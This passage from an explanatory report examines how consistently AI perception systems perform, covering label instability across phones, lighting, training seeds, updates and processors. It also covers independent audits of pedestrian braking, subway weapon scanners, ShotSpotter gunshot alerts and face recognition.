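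BridgeDrive's failure rate in the simulator was 5% on familiar routes and 25% on unfamiliar ones. If those rates held on real roads, and one stretch of road in ten contained something unfamiliar, its overall failure rate would be 7%. If only one in a thousand did, the rate would be 5.02%, and engineers would do better to work on familiar situations.

A model's safety also depends on which unfamiliar objects are common where it is used. A model that brakes for deer but misses pigs is safer in a region with many deer than in one with many loose pigs. Researchers choose test objects for variety, difficulty or the availability of a digital model, not for how often drivers encounter them.

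Collecting real examples would solve part of this problem, but it is slow. Mohan and colleagues point out that unusual objects are rare in traffic and that placing them there is dangerous. Among the earlier driving test sets they list, the largest made from real, unstaged images contains 58 different unfamiliar objects, and the largest simulated one contains 250. A company with a large fleet could estimate how often unfamiliar objects occur by having people review a random sample of its recordings. If the reviewers found none in a sample of 3,000 stretches of road, the company could claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than one stretch in a thousand contains an unfamiliar object.

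## Experiments that measure the same object again

A perception model can also fail on an object it labelled correctly a moment earlier. To measure this, researchers sense the same object again and change one thing, such as the phone, the lamp, the training run or the processor. Accuracy often stays nearly the same while many labels change. Lighting and exposure have larger effects, but the size of those effects depends heavily on how the researchers took the pictures. The processor matters least, unless the developer also lowers the precision of the arithmetic.

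### Five phones and one network

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones on one stand facing a computer screen and used curtains to block outside light. Their 1,537 source images showed water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. Apps made all five phones photograph each image as it appeared on the screen, and the researchers repeated this from five angles, for a total of 68,125 photographs. One fixed copy of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, labelled every photograph, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

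Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But the network labelled 14 to 17% of the images correctly on at least one phone and incorrectly on at least one other.

The network's labels can vary even between photographs from the same phone. A Samsung phone took two photographs of the same water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the network labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Instability was much lower within one phone, even across angles, than between phones. For most of the unstable images, the network's confidence was low, and about the same whether the label was right or wrong. For a smaller group, its confidence was very high on one phone and low on another.

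Cidon and colleagues then varied one step at a time. To vary compression and image processing, they started from raw photographs, which only the Samsung phone and the iPhone could supply.

| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three levels) | 54.0 to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9 to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Image processing (two desktop programs) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
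| Processor and operating system (five other phones, identical stored files) | Not reported | 0.64% |

The 0.64% instability came from JPEG decoding rather than the processors. Two of the phones decoded JPEG files slightly differently from the other three, and the instability disappeared with PNG files.

These percentages can't be added together, because one photograph may be sensitive to several of the changes. The figure for image processing is only a rough estimate for phones. No phone gives outsiders access to its full processing chain, so the researchers used ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop as substitutes. Two phones may differ more or less than those programs do.

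Retraining reduced instability between the Samsung phone and the iPhone. After ordinary further training on Samsung photographs, instability was 7.2%. Cidon and colleagues then added a penalty for responding differently to two versions of the same picture. Instability fell to 3.9% when the second version was a matching iPhone photograph, and to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. It was 4.5% when the second version was made by randomly changing colour, brightness and compression, which requires no second phone. The paper's headline reduction of about 75% seems to be relative to the model before any further training. Relative to ordinary further training, the reduction is 46%.

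Other remedies were less effective or changed the task. Converting raw photographs from both phones with the same program reduced instability by only 11.5% in relative terms. Counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top three reduced it by about 30%, but a car's braking system needs a single answer.

The phones photographed a flat screen, so the experiment leaves out glare on real glass and the way an object's apparent shape changes with the viewing angle. MobileNetV2 is also small and old, but larger models still respond to changes in image processing. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edited images in nine ways, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and compared the features computed by six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. The features often changed considerably, and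 one kind of blur reduced a CLIP-style classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. The edits were digital, so the study does not show how often a model would label photos from two real phones differently.

### What equal accuracy can hide

Suppose two devices each label 600 of the same 1,000 photographs correctly. If they are right on the same 600, they never disagree about which photographs are right. If they overlap as little as possible, both are right on only 200, and each is right on 400 that the other gets wrong, so they disagree on 800. In general, if the devices are right on a and b of n photographs and both are right on k, then

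disagreements = a + b − 2k, where k lies between max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b).

Accuracy gives a and b but not k. If the two devices' errors were independent, k would be 360 and the devices would disagree on 480 photographs. Measuring k requires a test in which both devices photograph the same objects.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort each pair of results into five groups:

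- a harmful flip, from right to wrong
- a correction, from wrong to right
- a persistent error, with the same wrong label twice
- a changed error, with two different wrong labels
- retained correctness.

The fall in accuracy equals the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. If a new camera causes 80 harmful flips (right to wrong) and 60 corrections (wrong to right) in 1,000 photographs, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, although 140 answers changed.

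These five counts still leave out some failures. Suppose the airport's scanner gives a gun a score of 0.83 on one pass and 0.48 on the next, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. "Gun" may still be the most likely label both times, so the result counts as retained correctness, but the second pass raises no alarm. Wei and colleagues studied how closely a tester could estimate the number of lost alarms from two complete sets of results without knowing which results belonged to the same image. Also knowing how many images in each class were right both times narrowed the possible range by 14 to 31% on average. They proved that knowing the other counts as well could not narrow it further. A tester who stores the two results for each object together can count the lost alarms directly.

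### Light and camera settings

Cidon and colleagues could not vary exposure because phones set it automatically. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied it to build the *ImageNet-ES* dataset, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room, with two ceiling lamps either on or off, and photographed them with a computer-controlled camera, varying its light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They photographed each test picture at 27 manual settings under each lighting condition, plus five times with automatic exposure. The full dataset contains 202,000 photographs.

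The network ResNet-50 correctly labelled 86.3% of the original pictures, 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure, and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual setting. For the largest DINOv2 model, the figures were 94.7%, 84.3% and 94.2%. Camera makers tune automatic exposure for human viewers, and some of the photographs that the models labelled most accurately were too bright for people to make out easily. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18 at a fixed manual setting.

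Digital distortions were a poor substitute for real photographs in training. When Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on strongly distorted images, its accuracy on other digitally distorted images rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with real photographs from the dark room, without digital distortions, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8%. But in the phone experiment, simulated distortions had worked almost as well as real photographs, perhaps because two phones differ mainly in processing that software can imitate.

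Out-of-distribution detectors also performed poorly on these photographs. ViM, the best of five methods at flagging new classes of object, accepted many badly exposed photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. The plain confidence score, an older and simpler method, was better at separating right labels from wrong ones. A detector chosen for its ability to flag new objects, such as grenades, may therefore miss photographs that are badly exposed because a lamp is failing.

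Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tried to improve recognition by photographing each scene at several exposures. On ImageNet-ES, CLIP labelled 87.6% of the original pictures correctly but only 49.0% of the automatically exposed photographs. Their method takes 27 exposures, keeps those whose features most resemble those of ordinary photographs, and chooses a label by vote. It labelled 87.9% correctly, and 86.7% with only six exposures. Adjusting brightness and colour in software after the automatic exposure did not help. The method suits a fixed camera and a still scene, since all 27 exposures take about 2.4 seconds.

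#### How much comes from the way the pictures were taken

A photograph of a picture depends on the picture's size, the zoom and the quality of the print or screen, as well as on light and camera settings. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested this on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a successor to ImageNet-ES that uses photographs of printed pictures instead of a screen. They took 20 of its 1,000 source pictures, printed each at two sizes and photographed each print at two zoom levels. They kept the camera, the five light levels and the exposure settings the same across the four set-ups. They also photographed four real objects, which were scale replicas of a dog, two cars and a frog.

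The table gives the average accuracy over 12 model configurations. Lens is a published method that takes several exposures and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. The last column gives what the accuracy would be with a perfect choice of exposure for each picture.

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
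| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Published photographs of the same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Four real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 97.9% |

Changing only the print size and zoom raised accuracy with automatic exposure from 54% to 88%. In the first set-up, most pictures were only about 300 pixels wide in the photograph, as a distant object would be. Lens's accuracy was 21 points higher than automatic exposure's on the published photographs, but slightly lower in all four new set-ups and 11 points lower on the real objects.

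Yuan and colleagues do not know why the published photographs are so much harder. They suggest that the printing was worse and that automatic exposure responded to the white page around a small picture. Their camera and lights also differed from the originals, and they used only 20 pictures and four objects. Still, the results make the large drop on ImageNet-ES harder to interpret, since that collection also consists of photographs of pictures. The screen and the framing may partly explain both the drop and the gain from taking several exposures. Better exposure can help, since a perfect choice beat automatic exposure in every set-up, but it is uncertain how much of that gain a working method would achieve outside the laboratory.

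### Training the same model again

Training usually starts from random parameter values and uses the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

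A learned system is underspecified when many models do equally well on the training data and the usual test, and the training program returns one of them arbitrarily. Underspecification also occurred in 30 copies of BiT, a much larger model, all trained from the same pretrained network. Their accuracy varied by about 0.1 points on ordinary images and by 1.9 points on images with very low contrast.

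Individual labels varied more than the averages. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and to 51% of the household photographs in ObjectNet. For BiT, the shares were 6% and 25%. These figures include images to which both copies gave wrong but different labels.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROC varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration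 on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could receive well-calibrated scores from one copy and misleading scores from the other, and the usual test would not have distinguished the two.

*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) compares two training runs of a model that summarises the movement between two frames of robot video as codes from a list of 128. After the best possible matching of the two lists, the runs agreed on 4.1% of codes, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. The runs also differed in length, and one of them changed processors midway. Training rewards the model for reconstructing the video well but does not fix which movement gets which code, whereas a classifier's training data fix what "pedestrian" refers to. The result is therefore more a reason for caution in building on such codes than evidence about labels.

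### Labels that an update turns from right to wrong

A software update often contains a model retrained on more data or more classes. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) study negative flips, which are test images that the old model labelled correctly and the new model labels incorrectly. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that are negative flips.

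In one ImageNet experiment, the new model learned additional classes. It misclassified 6.1% of the old-class images after the old model had classified them correctly, even though the error rate on those classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. A buyer who compared only the error rates would have missed these new errors. About 9.4% of the images must have gone from wrong to right to produce the net improvement. In another update, the error rate on the old classes rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.2% of the images went from right to wrong.

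Retraining alone probably causes some of these flips. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Two of the copies had almost equal accuracy but disagreed on 16% of labels, so replacing one with the other could change up to about 8% of labels from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

Ricci and colleagues attribute other flips to the new classes. Each added class narrows the gap between the score of the right class and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Their method gives the new classes an artificial advantage during training, so the model has to learn wider gaps for the old ones. It also trains the new model to imitate the old model where the old one was right. In the update with 9.2% negative flips, the method reduced them to 6.1% and barely changed the overall error rate, from 32.9% to 32.8%. The remaining flips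 could still surprise a user who had come to rely on the old model for particular objects.

### The same model on another processor

Processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. This can change a yes-or-no decision only if the score s is within the numerical error δ of the threshold t, or |s − t| ≤ |δ|. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.0001 can change the decision for a bag with a score of 0.50005, but not for one with a score of 0.83.

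In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often decisions changed when they varied only the arithmetic and kept the model, records and threshold fixed. Their models made decisions about people from text and tables, but image models use the same kinds of arithmetic. On three different processors, a language model using strict 32-bit arithmetic made the same 204,204 decisions as it did with 64-bit arithmetic. With TF32, a faster setting that rounds numbers more coarsely, about 40 decisions changed on each of two processors, and many of the people affected differed between the two. Some software switches TF32 on by default. Lower precision had a much larger effect on a second model, which selected 54% of people in one task instead of 45% when it used 8-bit numbers.

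*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) separates the effects of processor type and arithmetic precision in AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. When the main part of the network used 16-bit arithmetic, switching processor types changed the top-ranked prediction 13.3 percentage points more often than recompiling the program on a single processor did. With 32-bit arithmetic, the difference was 0.3 points. About 70 to 71% of predictions were successful in every case, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

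Jadhav's robot-video model was far more sensitive to arithmetic precision. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 74% of its codes, and switching to TF32 changed 21%. In an untrained version, the switch to 16 bits changed only 2% of the codes. Training had apparently placed many inputs close to the boundaries between codes.

Faulty software can cause larger differences than rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 100,000 artificial models from parts of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on processors from five makers. They counted two outputs as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. Agreement with NVIDIA's processor was 99.8% for AMD, 99.6% for Intel, 95% for Huawei and 86% for a Mac. The causes of disagreement included incorrectly written operations and different treatment of exceptional values such as infinity.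 Because the models were random combinations with random inputs, these figures do not show how often a real detector's labels would change, but they are a reason to rerun a test after moving a model to another maker's processor.

### A test plan for reproducibility

Suppose an airport wants to know whether five scanners of the same type agree, and whether a software update changes their results. Testers could pack 300 bags, half of them containing guns, and send each bag through every scanner three times. That takes 4,500 scans, a little over two days' traffic in a lane that handles 2,000 bags a day. If the scanners store their raw readings, the testers can run the old and new software on the same readings and get 9,000 labels. If the update changes how the scanners take readings, the testers have to scan the bags again.

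To compare scanners, testers must put every bag through every scanner. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) shows how a comparison can mislead when devices are not tested on the same objects. In 11 of 13 classes of waste, accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between two phones, but for mango peel and potato peel it differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points. This larger gap arose because all the hardest pieces of peel happened to be in front of the second phone, not because of the phone itself. Testers should also randomise the order of the scans, so that they don't mistake a gradual drift during the day for a difference between scanners.

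Each comparison isolates a different source of variation:

| What the testers compare | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same stored reading, run twice on one processor | Randomness in the software |
| The same stored reading on two processors | Differences in arithmetic or file decoding |
| The same raw reading with old and new software | Effect of the update |
| The same stored reading with models from separate training runs | Effect of the random seed |
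| The same bag in the same position, scanned again by one scanner | Sensor noise |
| The same bag, turned and scanned again by one scanner | Sensor noise and position |
| The same bag on two scanners | All of the above sensor effects, plus differences between scanners |

#### Which statistics to report

Instability is easy to understand, but it rises with the number of scans. If a scanner labels a certain bag correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that the bag gets both a right and a wrong label is 9.5% over two scans, 23% over five and 54% over fifteen. A report of instability should therefore give the number of scans per object. The pairwise disagreement rate, the share of pairs of scans in which one label is right and the other wrong, does not rise with the number of scans, so it is easier to compare between tests.

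Suppose each scanner in the example labels 90% of the bags correctly. Two scans of the same bag disagree 4% of the time on one scanner and 10% of the time on two different scanners. Cohen's kappa compares this agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 90% accuracy, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is 0.78 for one scanner and 0.44 for two. Kappa also depends on the mix of bags. If two scanners each flag 10 of 1,000 bags, and five of the flagged bags are the same, they agree on 99% of the bags, but kappa is only 0.49. Testers should therefore report raw agreement as well, and give the results for guns and harmless bags separately.

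The disagreement rates also show how much of the variance comes from each source. If a right label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance between scans of the same bag is half the disagreement rate. That is 0.02 on one scanner and 0.05 across scanners, so differences between scanners add 0.03. The total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the remaining 0.04 comes from some bags being harder than others. Repeats account for 22% of the variance, scanners for 33% and bags for 44%. Because all five scanners are equally accurate, the scanners' share comes from different scanners failing on different bags, and making one scanner more sensitive overall would not remove it.

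For the update, testers should report negative flips and corrections separately. If the old software labelled 300 bags correctly and none of them flips, the rule of three supports a claim that the update causes errors on fewer than 1% of such bags. Scanning each bag fifteen times does not give 4,500 independent trials. The estimate of the variance between scanners is rough because five scanners are a small sample of those in use.

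Testers who try to correct for differences between devices need to keep some objects out of the correction. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), on measuring the cloudiness of water with phones, warns that a sample's own reference value must not influence the correction applied to it. Otherwise the correction will look better than it is. Zhang and Chu recommend a similar precaution for arithmetic, which is to list the permitted settings before the test and report the range of results over them.

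If repeated scans are expensive, testers can choose the objects that the model is most likely to get wrong. Wei and colleagues applied 18 digital distortions to each image and ranked the images by the average probability that the model gave to the right class. They tested this with 44 models on ImageNet-ES and its printed successor. Under mild changes in light and exposure, rephotographing the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures for images shown on a screen and 45% for printed images. Ranking by ordinary confidence found 58% and 36%, and a random choice would find about 20%. Under the most extreme conditions in print, the ranking was hardly better than a random choice. Testing the riskiest images helps find failures, but it overstates how common they are unless testers also rephotograph a random sample of the other images and weight the results.

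## Independent tests and audits of finished products

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers could rerun, retrain or take apart. Outside testers of a finished product can usually only present it with inputs and record how it responds. Their tests cover the whole chain from sensor to action, and some have exposed serious failures. In one test, two of three cars never slowed for a dummy pedestrian wearing reflective strips. Audits of the same product can give very different figures. For a gunshot detector in New York, published figures range from 8% to almost 98%, largely because they were calculated with different denominators.

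### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking that looks for pedestrians and brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, rates these systems with dummies in dark, ordinary clothes. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), conducted for the institute, varied the clothes and the street lighting.

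Testers drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h at night towards an adult dummy crossing the road from the near or far side. The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that American federal guidance recommends. Each combination was run up to three times, with testers stopping early if a car clearly failed or clearly succeeded twice in a row.

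The three cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of its 59 and the Subaru Forester in one of its 53. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights for the CR-V and CX-5.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
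|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

At 20 lux, both cars slowed for a dummy in plain black but did not respond at all when it wore reflective strips, which made it brighter. A lack of light therefore cannot explain the failures with reflective strips.

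Reflective strips send light back towards its source. A car's camera sits close enough to its headlights to receive much of that light, so the strips look very bright while the black cloth between them stays dark. People easily recognise a walking person from the movement of the joints alone, which is why workwear has strips there. A perception model trained mostly on whole figures may instead receive several separate bright bars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars saw such a "segmented form", but they call the cause unclear. The camera's automatic exposure could also contribute if it responds to the strips by darkening the rest of the picture. Radar does not depend on visible light, but at least one of the two cars that failed had it, since two of the three cars tested did.

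The testers recorded speeds and positions but not the labels each car's software gave to what it sensed, so they cannot tell whether a model missed the dummy or the braking software ignored a correct detection. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design for the dummy. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, one level below the Forester's, in the institute's earlier night-time test. Neither the paper nor the institute's release includes a reply from Honda or Mazda.

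### What a few runs per car can establish

It is easier to show that a car fails than that it is safe. If the testers stopped after two runs in each of the six combinations of lighting and direction, each failing car had 12 runs with the strips and never braked, so we can be 95% confident that it would respond in fewer than 22% of such runs. But a car that avoids the dummy in three runs out of three might, at the same confidence level, still hit it in up to 63% of such runs. Differences between neighbouring cells of the table, such as the CR-V's 95% and 62% for white clothes, may be due to chance.

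The overall collision rates depend on which clothes and lighting the testers chose and on the rule for stopping early, so they are not estimates of what happens on the road. The test used only one car of each model, so it also can't show whether two CR-Vs would behave alike.

The strips were on black clothes, whereas real workwear is usually bright orange or yellow. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested real workwear in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its testers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy, five times in each condition. The night runs were on low beams without street lighting. When the car gave a warning, the driver released the accelerator but did not brake.

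| Car | Dummy avoided at night, ordinary clothes | Dummy avoided at night, high-visibility workwear |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

So workwear doesn't defeat every system, and it may help some. The Accord gave a warning in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and none with workwear. If clothing made no difference, all three warnings would occur with ordinary clothes about one time in twelve, so this result alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing alongside the CR-V's, since both cars are Hondas. The Malibu's improvement could easily be due to chance.

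The individual runs also show how repeatable each car's response was. With the same dummy in the same ordinary clothes, the Accord did not respond in two runs, slowed to 17.5 km/h before hitting the dummy in a third, and stopped in time in the other two. A single run could therefore have recorded either a success or a complete failure. The Camry began to brake between 12.0 and 14.5 metres from the dummy in every run.

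Test results also go out of date. In 2019, earlier versions of these four models avoided the dummy in none of 16 night runs. The versions tested in 2025 avoided it in 12 of 20.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The scanners resemble walk-through metal detectors but use AI to distinguish weapons from other items. Police released the results about two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from the news outlet City & State (2024). They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns.

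Two sources give very different "false positive rates" for the same 118 false alerts. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives 4.29%, dividing by all scans. A post on the website of Hunter College's Roosevelt House gives 90%, dividing by the 130 alerts (118 false ones plus one for each knife). The first figure measures a passenger's chance of an unnecessary search, while the second measures how often an officer's search will be fruitless.

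Both figures depend on what counts as a target. Police would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal or legal tools, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024). If all 12 were legal, every alert was a false alarm for police purposes.

The trial gives a reasonable estimate of how often the scanners stop harmless passengers. At the same rate, a station that scanned 10,000 people a day would have about 430 false alerts. The trial gives no estimate of sensitivity, because nobody knows how many weapons passed through unflagged. There may have been no guns to find, especially since passengers could refuse a scan. The police did not report how many refused. Evolv did not answer the reporters' inquiries.

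### Gunshot alerts in New York

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses more than 2,000 microphones around New York to detect and locate gunfire. Software classifies each loud bang, and a company employee listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. An audit therefore measures the software and the employee together.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024) compared ShotSpotter's gunshot alerts with what officers found when they arrived. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Confirmation required evidence such as shell casings, a victim, video, a witness or an emergency call. Across the eight months examined, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. These months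 were not a random sample, because the auditors chose one of them for having ShotSpotter's worst performance.

Over the first half of 2023, ShotSpotter also scored above 90% in every borough on the measure in its contract, which is

alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

This score resembles sensitivity, but its numerator includes every alert, right or wrong, so more false alerts raise it. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. Another 200 alerts, all false, would have raised the score to 91%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* later criticised the contract for encouraging the company to over-report.

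The measure also counts every alert in the company's favour without confirmation, but counts a miss against it only if police learn of the shooting in some other way. If only a fifth of the 105 Manhattan alerts were real gunfire, the true sensitivity would have been at most 21 out of 51, or 41%.

SoundThinking's best-known accuracy figure, 97%, is calculated by treating an alert as correct unless a police force reports an error and the company's review agrees. An alert that officers could not confirm is therefore counted as correct if they did not report it as an error. Using the same method, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, gives 97.63% for 2022, with false positives making up 0.36%.

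| Figure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract score | All alerts, by alerts plus known misses | Over 90% in each borough, January to June 2023 |
| Company's accuracy | Based on errors that police forces reported, across all its clients | 97.63% in 2022 |
| Auditors' confirmed share | Alerts with evidence of a shooting, by all alerts | 13% in June 2023 |
| Unfounded share | Alerts that officers judged false, by all alerts | 5% in June 2023 |

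Edgeworth Economics checked whether police forces that seldom report errors had inflated the accuracy figure. It recalculated accuracy as if the forces that reported least had reported as often as the force at the tenth percentile, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. But this check would not reveal the inflation if most forces report only a small share of errors. In one month, New York's officers judged 5% of alerts unfounded, about 14 times the false positive rate that the vendor's clients reported overall. This suggests that many false alerts may never be reported to the vendor.

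SoundThinking (2024) replied that the auditors had measured the wrong thing, because a lack of evidence does not prove that nobody fired. It noted that revolvers do not eject their casings, shooters pick casings up, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company attached recordings from alerts that police had never confirmed, and said they contained obvious gunshots. The police also objected to judging the system by confirmed shootings, and both argued that its value is in getting help to victims faster. The auditors found that officers reached the scenes of ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than those of outdoor shots reported by phone.

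The objection is sound, so 13% is a lower limit on the share of alerts that were correct. If all 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, the share would be 95%. Neither the audit nor the company's figure can narrow this range, because both depend on assumptions about the unconfirmed alerts. Researchers could narrow it by having independent experts judge a random sample of the recordings, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks. They could measure sensitivity by firing guns at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) criticises the company for largely skipping validation testing and error-rate analysis.

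### A standing test of face recognition

Unlike gunshot detection, face recognition has a public test with known right answers that any maker can enter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the test continuously, using photographs that developers have not seen. It accepts a new version of the software from each maker at most once every four months, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test.

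In the identification test, the software searches a large database for the person in a photograph. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people and three smaller sets of less controlled pictures. The software can fail to find someone who is in the database, or return a match for someone who isn't. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases misses, so NIST compares products at a fixed rate of false matches. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading products each missed fewer than 1% of people at a false match rate of 0.3%.

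NIST also publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth, because the same threshold can produce very different false match rates across groups. Makers advertise their rankings. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in the identification test, which it called one of the industry's most "operationally relevant" evaluations.

### From portraits to live cameras

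Police use live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. These faces are moving, often turned away and unevenly lit, so a miss rate measured on portraits does not apply to them. British police forces knew that NIST had rated their algorithm highly but still arranged their own tests of how it performed in operation, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*.

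Even a low false-match rate can produce many false alerts in a large crowd. About 38,000 people passed the cameras during one police deployment on Oxford Street in London. A false-match rate of 0.3% would have produced about 114 false alerts. Live systems therefore need stricter thresholds, which make them miss more of the people they are looking for.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures this trade-off for a product that British police use. The laboratory used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 recruited people walked past the cameras about ten times each among the ordinary crowd. It ran the video through the Corsight software twice, both times with a watchlist of about 180,000 police photographs of other people. In one run, the watchlist also included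 photographs of the recruited participants.

| Threshold | Recruits recognised | False alerts (share of passes) | Recruits with a false alert | False-alert rate for Black women | False-alert rate for white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 (1.20%) | 27 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 (0.52%) | 10 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 (0.17%) | 3 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 (0.05%) | 1 | 0.33% | 0% |
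| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory's headline figures, for a threshold of 55 that police have used, are a recognition rate of 89% and one false alert in 5,700 passes with a watchlist of 18,000, or one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory calculated these two false-alert rates by dividing the measured rate by 10 and 100 respectively. The measured rate is very uncertain because it is based on seven false alerts involving only three people.

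In a crowd of 38,000, a rate of one false alert per 5,700 passes would produce about seven false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist were in the crowd, the system would recognise about nine of them, and a little over half of its alerts would be correct. If only one were there, about 12% of its alerts would be correct.

#### Results by group

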